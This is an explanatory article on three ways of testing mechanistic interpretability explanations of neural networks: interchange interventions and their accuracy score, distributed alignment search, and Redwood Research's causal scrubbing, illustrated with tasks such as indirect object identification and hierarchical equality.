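# Causal abstraction, causal scrubbing and circuit faithfulness scores: three tests of explanations of neural networks

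## Explanations of a network as graphs, and the interventions that test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically, through many small corrections, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers instead study the trained network to produce an explanation, which is a short description of which parts of the network take part in some behaviour, or of the rule by which those parts turn an input into an output.

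An explanation of this kind can fit every example its author looked at and still be wrong. Researchers test such explanations with interventions, in which they change numbers inside the network while it runs and check whether the output responds as it should if the explanation is right. Three families of test work this way: interchange interventions, causal scrubbing, and the faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores for "circuits". Researchers treat a good score as support for the explanation, but it is much less clear what the score tells them about the network.

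Anyone with a neural network's parameters can follow every multiplication, but the full arithmetic doesn't give a person a usable answer to questions such as whether the model will perform well on a certain kind of input. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab call this something of a paradox. The same access makes experiments easy, because a researcher can read any value inside the network and overwrite it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual obstacle to causal inference, quantities that nobody can observe, does not arise in a neural network.

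### A transformer drawn as a graph

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. To explain one, researchers first draw it as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges carry them from node to node.

A transformer language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which two kinds of component modify. An attention head gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, giving some positions more weight than others. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. Each layer has several attention heads followed by an MLP.

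Both kinds of component add their output to the residual stream and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, therefore write the stream after $L$ layers as a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector the network starts from, $a_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

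The graph's edges come from the sum. The input to a head in the fifth layer is the starting vector plus one term for every head and MLP in the first four layers. An edge can be drawn from each of those components to the head, carrying that component's term. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and among the most studied in interpretability research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At this level of detail, its graph has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, plus the input and the output.

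A network has many possible computational graphs, with different levels of detail, and an explanation is always about one of them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the same head at different token positions as separate nodes. Other researchers split MLPs into single neurons, or split a vector into directions. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) lets the researcher redraw the graph before testing, for instance by breaking a sum into its terms or merging several steps into one, provided that the new graph gives the same output on every input in the dataset.

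The explanation is often a graph too, but much smaller, so that a person can read it. The nodes of this graph, called the high-level model, are variables with a plain meaning, such as "the sum of the first two numbers" or "the name that occurs twice". The researcher states which part of the network corresponds to which variable. This correspondence is called the alignment, a sense of the word unrelated to making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

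### Activations, interventions and ablations

An activation is the value that a node computes on a particular input. Parameters stay fixed once training ends; activations are different for every sentence the network processes. To intervene on an activation, a researcher runs the network on some input, puts another value in the place of the one that the node computed, and lets the rest of the computation carry on from there. Barez and colleagues write the effect of intervening on a set of components $S$ as

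$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$, $\tilde h$ is the replacement value, and $M$ is some measure of how well the output does on the task. If the effect is near zero, this particular replacement made no difference to the measure.

Researchers can also study activations without changing them, which takes less work. They can train a small separate model, called a probe, to read some quantity off the activations. But a network can contain a quantity that it doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues prove this by building a small network in which a probe can read off a quantity that has no effect on the output. Overwriting the activation would reveal this, because the output would stay the same.

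The effect of an intervention depends on the replacement value. An intervention meant to remove a component's information is called an ablation, and three forms are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resampling ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input, drawn at random.

These interventions reflect different ideas of what it means for a part not to matter. Wang and colleagues decided against zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later nodes may depend on a component's average output as a constant offset, so setting that output to zero can do damage unrelated to the information the component carried. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes whatever varies across the reference set.

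Redwood Research asked what people mean when they call part of a network unimportant. People usually mean that the network doesn't need the information the part's activations carry about the current input, though it may need those activations to stay in their normal range. Replacing them with activations from a random other input matches this meaning closely, because the replacements have the ordinary properties of the part's activations but no connection to the current input. If people meant that nothing else in the network uses the activations, the right test would be to replace them with enormous numbers, which in practice would break almost any model.

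An interchange intervention also uses an activation from another input, so it can be the same operation on the network as a resampling ablation. A researcher who ablates a part that supposedly does not matter expects the behaviour to stay the same, whereas one who performs an interchange intervention usually expects a specific new output, computed in advance from the high-level model. Papers often call all of these operations "activation patching".

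### The indirect object identification task

Many studies that compare such tests use the same small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. A typical input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice, and the network has to produce the other name, which is the indirect object.

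The task suits this kind of work because the answer is unambiguous and a simple algorithm can find it. The algorithm collects the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Performance is also easy to measure, usually by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, so there is a consistent behaviour to explain.

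IOI also shows how the choice of replacement value can change what an ablation tests. For their mean ablations, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that some name is duplicated, which is part of what the network needs to solve the task.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the replacement activations come from a sentence in which a random name replaces one of the original names, the experiment tests how the network prefers the indirect object to a random name. This is a different question from how the network produces the indirect object in the first place, which may involve different parts of the network.

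### Where a computation happens, and what it computes

Explanations of networks contain two kinds of claim, and conflating them causes much confusion. A location claim is that certain parts of the network do the task. A rule claim is that a certain part stores a variable V, and that the network computes its output from V by a function F. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "where" and the "what" of an explanation, and sorts methods by which one the researcher settles first. A researcher can search for a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then try to interpret it, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that carries it out.

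A location claim can be true while the rule claim that goes with it is false. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and has three internal nodes, P, Q and R (a variation on the example Geiger and colleagues used to introduce their method). P stores $x$, Q stores $y + z$, and the output is P plus Q. R has no effect on the output. A researcher who doesn't know this proposes that P and Q do the task, that P stores $x + y$, that Q stores $z$, and that the network adds the two.

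The location claim is correct. Ablating R in any of the three ways leaves every sum correct, while ablating P causes errors, as it should if P matters. These ablations don't test the rule claim. The claimed rule also gives the right answer on every ordinary input, because $(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)$.

To expose the error, we have to make the two rules give different outputs. Suppose we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but give P the value it has on (4, 5, 6). If P stored the sum of the first two numbers, it would now hold 9, and the output would be 9 + 3 = 12. But P actually holds 4, Q still holds 2 + 3 = 5, and the network outputs 9. The proposed rule is therefore false, even though the explanation includes exactly the right nodes.

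Scoring each node's importance would not have shown what P and Q store or how the network combines them. Geiger and colleagues make this objection to attribution methods, which assign each part of a network a number for its contribution to the output.

A rule claim can also be true but cover very little of what the network does. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues use a high-level model in which the network first finds the position of the right answer among the options and then retrieves the letter at that position. They represent the first step as a lookup table, although most of the difficulty of answering a question lies there. A researcher could confirm that some part of the network stores the position without learning anything about how the network computed it.

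The field now evaluates methods for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task separately from methods for finding where a network stores a given variable. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues has a track for each, with different scores, and a public competition later in 2025 kept the same two tracks (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

### The three tests

Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford University developed interchange interventions, which test a rule claim by swapping an activation between two inputs, making the matching swap in the high-level model, and comparing the network's output with the high-level model's. These interventions are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which describes when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers the theory as a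 foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, developed causal scrubbing. The method replaces activations throughout the network in every way that should not hurt performance if the explanation is correct, and measures how much performance remains. The explanation has to specify which parts of the network matter and which distinctions between inputs each part tracks, so a single score reflects both.

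The third family comes from the IOI study by Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. A circuit here is a subset of the network's nodes or edges that supposedly carries out a task. They score it by whether it performs as well as the whole network (faithfulness), whether it contains everything the network uses for the task (completeness), and whether it is free of parts the task does not need (minimality). Their proposed circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, and they matched the main groups of heads to the three steps of the name-finding algorithm. The three scores directly test only the choice of heads.

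A wrong explanation can pass any of these tests if none of the replacements happens to expose its error, as when the wrong rule for the adding network passes every ablation of R. A false acceptance is a high score for an explanation that is wrong or leaves out something important. How strongly a pass supports an explanation depends on which false acceptances the test allows, which depends on how the researcher chooses the replacements and computes the score.

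## Interchange interventions and their accuracy score

Interchange interventions test whether a high-level model is a causal abstraction of a neural network. Researchers studied causal abstraction before anyone applied it to neural networks.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) illustrates the relation with a petition. In the detailed description, 99 people each vote yes or no, and two advertisements influence their votes. The coarse description sorts the people into three groups of 33 and records only how many in each group vote yes and whether the petition passes, which takes more than 49 yes votes.

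Suppose we force 20 members of the first group to vote yes and the other 13 to vote no. We can run the detailed model with those votes and then count, or we can translate the intervention into "set the first group's count to 20" and run the coarse model. The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same result for every intervention that can be translated. Forcing a single person's vote can't be translated, because the coarse model has no variable for one person.

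### Causal abstraction as a commuting diagram

Interpretability researchers build on a definition that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019. For a network $N$ and a high-level model $H$, it needs two translations. The function $\tau$ turns a complete state of the network, meaning the value of every node, into a complete state of the high-level model. The function $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. $H$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

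$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

where $N_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention. Mathematicians draw this as a square with two routes between opposite corners: intervene and then translate, or translate and then intervene. The diagram "commutes" when both routes end at the same state.

In constructive abstraction, the version relevant here, $\tau$ comes from an alignment. The alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of nodes, with no overlap between groups, and a separate function that turns the group's activations into a value of the variable. Geiger and colleagues (2025) show that every such alignment combines three operations. Marginalisation drops the nodes that have no counterpart and links their inputs directly to the nodes that depended on them. Variable merge treats a group of nodes as one variable. Value merge treats different values as the same, just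 as the coarse model of the petition ignores which 20 people voted yes.

### What an experiment compares

Checking the equation directly would require setting the nodes to every possible combination of values and knowing what each activation stands for, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers instead run the network and the high-level model on the same input, and let the activation stand for whatever value the high-level variable has on that input. Geiger and colleagues leave the translation undefined for activations that no input produces. If two inputs give the same activation but different values of the variable, no consistent translation exists and the abstraction fails for that alignment.

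This restricts the test to interchange interventions, because only they insert activations with a known translation. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), also compares only the final outputs and ignores the rest of the state. For a variable $V$ and the group of nodes $S$ aligned with it,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{N_{S\leftarrow S(s)}(b) = H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big\}\Big]$$

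Here $b$ is the base input and $s$ is the source input. On the source, $S(s)$ is the activations of $S$ and $V(s)$ is the value of $V$. The bracket is 1 if the network's output matches the high-level model's and 0 if it doesn't. $P$ is the distribution the researcher draws the pairs from. When base and source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the high-level model agree.

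Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version of the score, in which any measure of distance or similarity between the two results can replace the 0-1 comparison. In one of their examples, a model that adds only multiples of ten approximates ordinary addition. The model rounds two numbers down to the nearest ten and adds them, and its result is compared with the true sum rounded down. The two differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens 45% of the time if all digits are equally likely. A 0-1 comparison would give a score of 55%, whereas the average distance is 4.5, which is small if the numbers are in the thousands.

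Beckers and colleagues proposed taking the largest distance instead of the average, so that many successes can't obscure a rare but serious disagreement.

### The hierarchical equality task

Much of the work on IIA uses a task with four objects as input. The right answer is (x1==x2)==(x3==x4), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. The natural high-level model has two intermediate variables, left equality and right equality, and outputs whether they have the same value.

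Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C) and the source input is (D, E, F, F). Only the left pair matches in the base and only the right pair matches in the source, so the answer is false for both. Replacing the base's left equality with the source's makes both equalities false, so the high-level model predicts true.

We run the network on (A, A, B, C), but give the nodes aligned with left equality the activations they have on (D, E, F, F). The result counts as a match only if the network outputs true. If those nodes had no effect, the network would still output false. If they carried its final answer, the network would output its answer for (D, E, F, F), which is also false.

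Many base-source pairs test less than this one. With the source (D, D, F, G), left equality is true in both inputs, so the predicted answer stays false, and even nodes with no effect on the output would produce it. If left equality differs between base and source half the time, such nodes score 50%. If all four objects are drawn at random from three shapes, the two left objects are equal in a third of inputs, and these nodes score 5/9, or about 56%. An IIA of 60% therefore means little unless we know how the researcher chose the base-source pairs.

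Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that solves the three-shape version. Four neurons in its first hidden layer encode the difference between the first two objects, and are all zero when the objects are the same. Four others do this for the second pair. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two variables. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, gives another 531,441. The code that accompanies the paper checks every combination, and the commuting equation holds for all of them. Such an exhaustive check is feasible only because the task is so small.

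### Distributed alignment search

A trained network does not necessarily store each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this problem in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive, which gives the correct answer for all four possible inputs.

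Suppose we align the first neuron with the first input and the second neuron with the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping the first variable should give 1 AND 1, which is true. The swap changes the first neuron from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves the second at 0.94. The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". But if we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before swapping, the first coordinate is exactly the first input. The swap then produces the same state as the input (1, 1), the sum is 0.08, and the network outputs "true". The network stores both inputs separately, but along directions that don't coincide with its neurons.

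Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level model and a layer of the network, and divides the layer's coordinates into blocks. Each high-level variable gets a block of a fixed size, and the remaining coordinates form a leftover block.
2. The researcher builds a training set. Each example contains a base input, one or more source inputs, the variables to swap, and the output that the high-level model predicts after the swap.
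3. An optimiser trains an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates (and may reflect) the layer's activation vector without stretching it. For each example, the procedure rotates the base and source vectors, copies the chosen blocks from the sources into the base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its computation. It then adjusts $R$ so that the network's output moves closer to the predicted one. The network's own parameters don't change.
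4. The researcher computes IIA with the finished matrix, on pairs that the training did not use.

If $h(b)$ is the layer's activation vector on the base and $h(s_j)$ the vector on source $j$, the third step replaces $h(b)$ with

$$h^* = R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h(b) + \sum_j P_j\,R\,h(s_j)\Big)$$

where $P_j$ keeps the coordinates of the block that comes from source $j$ and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ keeps every coordinate that stays with the base. The block sizes are a guess that the researcher has to make beforehand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, removes this guess by learning the boundaries between blocks together with the rotation.

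The fourth step matters because the optimiser adjusts $R$ to raise the score, so a high score on the training pairs could partly reflect overfitting to those pairs. The 2023 results of Geiger and colleagues have this weakness because they measured IIA on the training data and reported the best of three runs.

They trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality and tested three high-level models. The first computes both equalities, the second computes only the left one and does the rest in the final step, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. All three solve the task perfectly, so ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The ranges below cover six combinations of layer width and block size.

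| High-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Search over groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.60 |
| Left equality only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.50 |

IIA separates the models here. The first layer behaves as though it stores the two equalities, while swapping the first object's identity scores no better than chance. The comparison with unrotated neurons is flawed, because that search covered only groups of neighbouring neurons. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation for both equalities with the closest assignment of whole neurons, they got 0.73, so the search had missed better groups.

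A second experiment shows that a perfect score can be weak evidence that a variable is named correctly. Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that was trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in a single word, as in "someone in a taxi", which implies "someone in a car". A negation in both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The high-level model has one variable for whether a negation is present and one for whether the first of the two differing words implies the second. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 100%.

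A second trained rotation split the "implies" block almost perfectly, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, into one part for the identity of the first word and one for the identity of the second. The block held the words themselves, such as "taxi" and "car", and the network need not have worked out how they are related by that point. The same analysis of the equality network gave an IIA of 0.50 to 0.51, so its left-equality block did not contain the identity of the first object in this way.

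The 100% score for BERT is correct, because value merge lets many word pairs count as the single value "implies", and swapping two words also swaps the relation between them. The score supports the claim that the block affects the answer only through this relation. It doesn't show whether the network has already computed the relation in layer 9, which only the second rotation tested.

### When 100% IIA implies causal abstraction

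The definition of causal abstraction compares complete states, while IIA compares only outputs. For a high-level model with a single intermediate variable $V$, however, an IIA of 100% over all possible pairs of inputs guarantees that the complete states agree too. After an interchange intervention, the complete state of the high-level model consists of the inputs, $V$ and the output. The inputs agree because both models receive the same base. $V$ agrees because the translation gives the inserted activation whatever value $V$ has on the source. The outputs agree because IIA is 100%.

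Two inputs might produce the same activation but different values of $V$, and then no translation from activations to values of $V$ would exist. A perfect score also rules this out, unless the two values lead to the same output for every base input. In that case, the difference between the values never affects the high-level model's output, and merging them fixes the problem.

A researcher can reduce a larger high-level model to this simple case by marginalising every intermediate variable except one. For hierarchical equality, this could leave a model that computes left equality and then works out the answer from it and the last two objects. Perfect scores for several variables, each tested alone, therefore establish several reduced abstractions. Stanford AI Lab calls the whole high-level model a causal abstraction once all its variables have been matched with parts of the network, but testing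 each variable separately is not enough to establish this.

Testing each variable separately doesn't show what happens when two change at once. A network might keep a backup copy of some information and answer correctly when only one of the two corresponding parts differs from that copy, but fail when both do.

Testing joint swaps closes this gap, but a gap remains when one variable depends on another. Suppose the high-level model computes $V_2$ from $V_1$ and the output from $V_2$. When we overwrite the nodes for $V_1$, the definition requires the nodes for $V_2$ to take on an activation that translates to the new value of $V_2$. IIA doesn't measure those nodes, so they could keep their old value while the right answer reaches the output through nodes outside the alignment.

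Variables in separate blocks of the same layer, like the two equalities, do not have this second problem, because overwriting one block leaves the others unchanged. For these variables, a perfect score on all inputs is sufficient if it includes the joint swaps.

### Interchange abstraction

Even where the argument holds, it covers only activations that inputs produce. Lorenz and Tull define the resulting relation separately, as interchange abstraction. The researcher picks any non-overlapping sets of high-level variables and takes each set's values from its own source input. The network and the high-level model must then agree after translation, for every choice of sets and inputs. Lorenz and Tull show that this is constructive abstraction restricted to states in which the activations in each swapped set come from a single input, though different sets may use different inputs.

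A perfect IIA for one variable over all pairs establishes interchange abstraction for the reduced model. It doesn't establish constructive abstraction as Beckers and Halpern define it, because they require a translation for every possible activation. Geiger and colleagues allow gaps in the translation, so the same result can count as constructive abstraction under their definition. What it means to call a high-level model a "perfect abstraction" of a network therefore depends on which definition is used.

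Setting a group of nodes to zero, or to values a researcher writes by hand, usually creates a state that no input produces, and interchange abstraction can't be used to predict what the network will then do. Nobody can test every sentence or every vector of real numbers, so a reported 100% for a trained network describes a sample of input pairs, which may leave out inputs on which the abstraction fails.

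Lorenz and Tull define a distributed version of interchange abstraction for DAS. An invertible function first re-expresses the network's state in new coordinates, and interchange abstraction must then hold in those coordinates. Earlier work had used distributed interchange interventions without defining the relation they were meant to test. The new definition allows invertible functions other than rotations, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that a translation can be so entangled that it gives little insight into the network's behaviour.

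## Causal scrubbing

An IIA score depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher chose. Causal scrubbing leaves the researcher fewer choices because an algorithm chooses the replacements once the researcher has written down an explanation and chosen a dataset.

Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022. At the time, interpretability researchers designed new checks for each study, and judging the results took a deep understanding of both the explanation and the network. The team wanted a test closer to the automatic tests that programmers run on software.

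### The three parts of a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing tests explanations of the expected value of some function $f$ over a dataset. Usually $f$ is the network's loss, which measures how badly its predictions miss the correct labels. Each item in the dataset includes its label, and the last node of the graph calculates the loss.

A hypothesis about this behaviour has three parts:

- $G$ is a computational graph of the network that gives the same output as $f$ on every input in the dataset.
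- $I$ is the interpretation, which is the high-level model. It takes the same inputs as $G$.
- $c$ is the correspondence, which matches each node of $I$ with its own node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an edge between two nodes, $G$ must have an edge between their counterparts.

If a node or edge of $G$ has no counterpart in $I$, it is unimportant according to the hypothesis.

Geiger and colleagues later restated causal scrubbing in the language of causal abstraction, but its correspondence only pairs up nodes, while the translation $\tau$ also gives a rule for turning an activation into a value. Causal scrubbing therefore tests the weaker claim that if two inputs give a node of $I$ the same value, the network can use either input's activation at the matching node of $G$. Redwood Research considers this enough for a meaningful test, but not enough to rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

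A researcher can redraw $G$ in elaborate ways before the test. Suppose they think that a head's output is roughly a known function of the input, $\phi(x)$. They can split the output into $\phi(x)$ and the remaining error, and claim that only $\phi(x)$ matters. Although each such rewrite seems harmless, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work, calls the freedom to make them one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

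### The algorithm on a small example

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C take the numbers as input, and node D combines their results into a prediction. According to the hypothesis, A computes whether $x_1$ is above 3, B computes whether $x_2$ is above 3, D computes whether either condition holds, and C and $x_3$ don't matter.

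With some numbers filled in, one scrubbed run could go like this:

1. The algorithm draws a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". It keeps the label to calculate the loss at the end.
2. The loss depends on D. In the interpretation, D is true on the reference, so D's activation may come from any input on which $x_1$ or $x_2$ is above 3. The algorithm picks one at random, say (1, 9, 2).
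3. D depends on A and B. On (1, 9, 2), the interpretation makes A false and B true. For A, the algorithm draws an input on which $x_1$ is not above 3, say (2, 8, 5). For B, it draws one on which $x_2$ is above 3, say (0, 4, 1). C is unimportant, so its activation may come from any input at all, say (8, 1, 3).
4. A should depend only on $x_1$. The algorithm keeps the 2 from (2, 8, 5) and takes the other two numbers from a random input, so A might run on (2, 2, 9). Likewise, B keeps its 4 and might run on (3, 4, 8).
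5. The network computes A, B and C on these three inputs and passes the results to D. The loss node compares D's prediction with the reference's label.

If the hypothesis is right, D still predicts "true", although the network used none of the reference's numbers. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ were above 3 in the reference, while only B's number is above 3 in the scrubbed run. The run therefore also tests whether D gives the same output in both cases, as an OR should.

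For deeper graphs, the algorithm repeats this step recursively. To compute a node's activation, it chooses an input for each of the node's parents, then does the same for those parents, until it reaches the network's input. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such runs, and it should be close to the network's ordinary loss if the hypothesis is accurate.

This procedure can detect the false explanation of the adding network described earlier. The network stores $x$ in P and $y + z$ in Q, but the proposed explanation is that P stores $x + y$ and Q stores $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the explanation were right, the output would still be 6 after taking P's activation from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and Q's from any input whose third number is 3, such as (5, 1, 3). With these replacements, P contains 0 and Q contains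 1 + 3 = 4, so the network outputs 4.

Unlike an interchange intervention, causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged. A reader asked whether it could also make replacements that should change the output, and check that the output changes. A co-author replied that such replacements might take the network so far from its normal operation that even a correct hypothesis would fail the test.

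### Treeification

In an ordinary run, every node that reads A receives the same activation from it, but in a scrubbed run these nodes may receive different ones. If D and another node E both read A, the algorithm chooses an input for A separately for each.

Redwood Research describes this as "treeifying" the graph, which means copying every shared node until each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Replacing the activation of one copy of a node is then the same as replacing all the inputs that feed into that copy.

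The algorithm never builds the whole tree, but it has to visit an important node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. A path through a transformer passes through one head or none in each layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 13 options in each, so there are $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, before counting the MLPs. Scrubbing an interpretation that included all of those heads and connections would be infeasible.

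The team that developed causal scrubbing confirmed in a comment that the compute it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, and mentioned several efforts to fix this. The size of the network matters less, because an unimportant node gets the activation it has in a normal run on a random input. In the team's most detailed hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, each scrubbed run combined up to 51 inputs. One attention head accounted for 42 of them, one for each position in the sequence.

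### The most random inputs the hypothesis allows

After treeification, a scrubbed run is an ordinary run of a larger graph on a list of inputs $(d_1, \dots, d_n)$, one for each path, so the algorithm defines a probability distribution over such lists. Chan and colleagues prove two results about this distribution for hypotheses in which every node of $G$ has a counterpart in $I$. A researcher can put any hypothesis in this form by giving the unimportant nodes counterparts that always have the same value.

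The first result is that each node of the interpretation receives each combination of values from its parents as often in scrubbed runs as in ordinary runs. In the example, if A is false and B is true on a fifth of the dataset, D receives this combination in a fifth of scrubbed runs. This holds because each input that the algorithm draws, considered alone, follows the distribution of the dataset. The reference input is drawn from that distribution. Replacing an input with a random one that agrees on some value preserves the distribution, because the frequency of that value doesn't change and every input with that value remains equally likely.

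The second result is that, among all distributions with this property, the algorithm's has the highest entropy. Entropy, written $H$, measures how random a quantity is. The proof goes through the tree one node at a time, from the output towards the inputs. Let $y$ be the value of the current node, $\mathbf{x}$ the values of its parents, and $\mathbf{z}$ the values on the other branches that the proof has reached so far. Since $\mathbf{x}$ determines $y$,

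$$H(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z}) = H(\mathbf{x}) + H(y, \mathbf{z}) - H(y) - \mathrm{MI}(\mathbf{x}; \mathbf{z} \mid y)$$

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ share once $y$ is known. The first result fixes $H(\mathbf{x})$ and $H(y)$, and the previous step of the proof showed that $H(y, \mathbf{z})$ is as large as possible, so the total is largest when the last term is zero. The algorithm makes it zero because it chooses the inputs for a node's parents using only the node's value, not what it drew for the other branches.

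This gives a precise meaning to resampling activations in every way that the hypothesis allows. Only the values in the interpretation connect the inputs to each other. The proof also shows where the randomness comes from:

$$H(d_1, \dots, d_n) = H(\text{output}) + \sum_u \big[H(\text{inputs to } u) - H(\text{value of } u)\big]$$

The sum runs over the nodes $u$ of the treeified interpretation, and each term is the amount of information that $u$ discards. A more specific hypothesis usually allows the algorithm to make more replacements, often several layers deep. Redwood Research therefore expects performance to drop as a hypothesis becomes more specific, unless the hypothesis is exactly right.

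### Loss recovered

The scrubbed loss needs a scale, so Redwood Research converts it to a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact network's average loss, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its average loss with the labels randomly shuffled among its outputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if the scrubbed network's average loss equals $L_{\text{model}}$, and 0% if it equals $L_{\text{shuffled}}$.

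A more familiar baseline would be a guess based only on how common each label is. "Causal Scrubbing" uses shuffled labels instead because it aims to explain why the network makes its guesses. Someone with no idea how the network works could still propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Scrubbing that hypothesis gives exactly the shuffled loss, so having no explanation scores zero.

The shuffled loss is higher than the loss of a well-calibrated guess, because a network that is confident on the real labels is just as confident on the shuffled ones, where it is often wrong. This can inflate the score. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and always gives the right answer a probability of 99%. Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.01, and the shuffled loss is 2.31. If the scrubbed network is equally confident but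 wrong 15% of the time, the loss recovered is 70%. But a network that ignores the question and gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, so it also recovers 70%.

The score can also go above 100% or below zero, and the authors consider it an aid for comparing losses rather than a meaningful fraction. A few months after publication, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret it: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He suggested using the score to search for explanations, but judging the explanations by how useful they are, for example in finding inputs that make the network fail.

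### Comparing averages rather than individual outputs

Loss recovered compares two averages, so lower loss on some inputs can cancel out higher loss on others. If the network has losses of 1 and 3 on two inputs, and scrubbing changes them to 3 and 1, the average is still 2 and the hypothesis scores 100%. IIA doesn't have this problem because it compares outputs one at a time.

Chan and colleagues accepted this because part of a network's behaviour may be noise. To predict each output, a hypothesis would have to explain what causes the noise. Even a network with random parameters, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. They add that predicting every output correctly still wouldn't prove the claims about the network's internals.

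A comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a later post about the method, suggests averaging the absolute change in loss on each input instead, which would give 2 rather than 0 in the example above. It also says the choice between the two measures was controversial even among the method's developers. Comparing input by input would make cancellation harder, though several errors could still cancel within a single input.

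### The case for resampling

Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero and mean ablation for three reasons, which Chan and colleagues set out in detail.

Replacing an activation with its mean can be as arbitrary as replacing it with zero, because both values may be far from every real activation and put the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs. For example, if a component's activations form a ring in two dimensions, their mean is in the empty middle.

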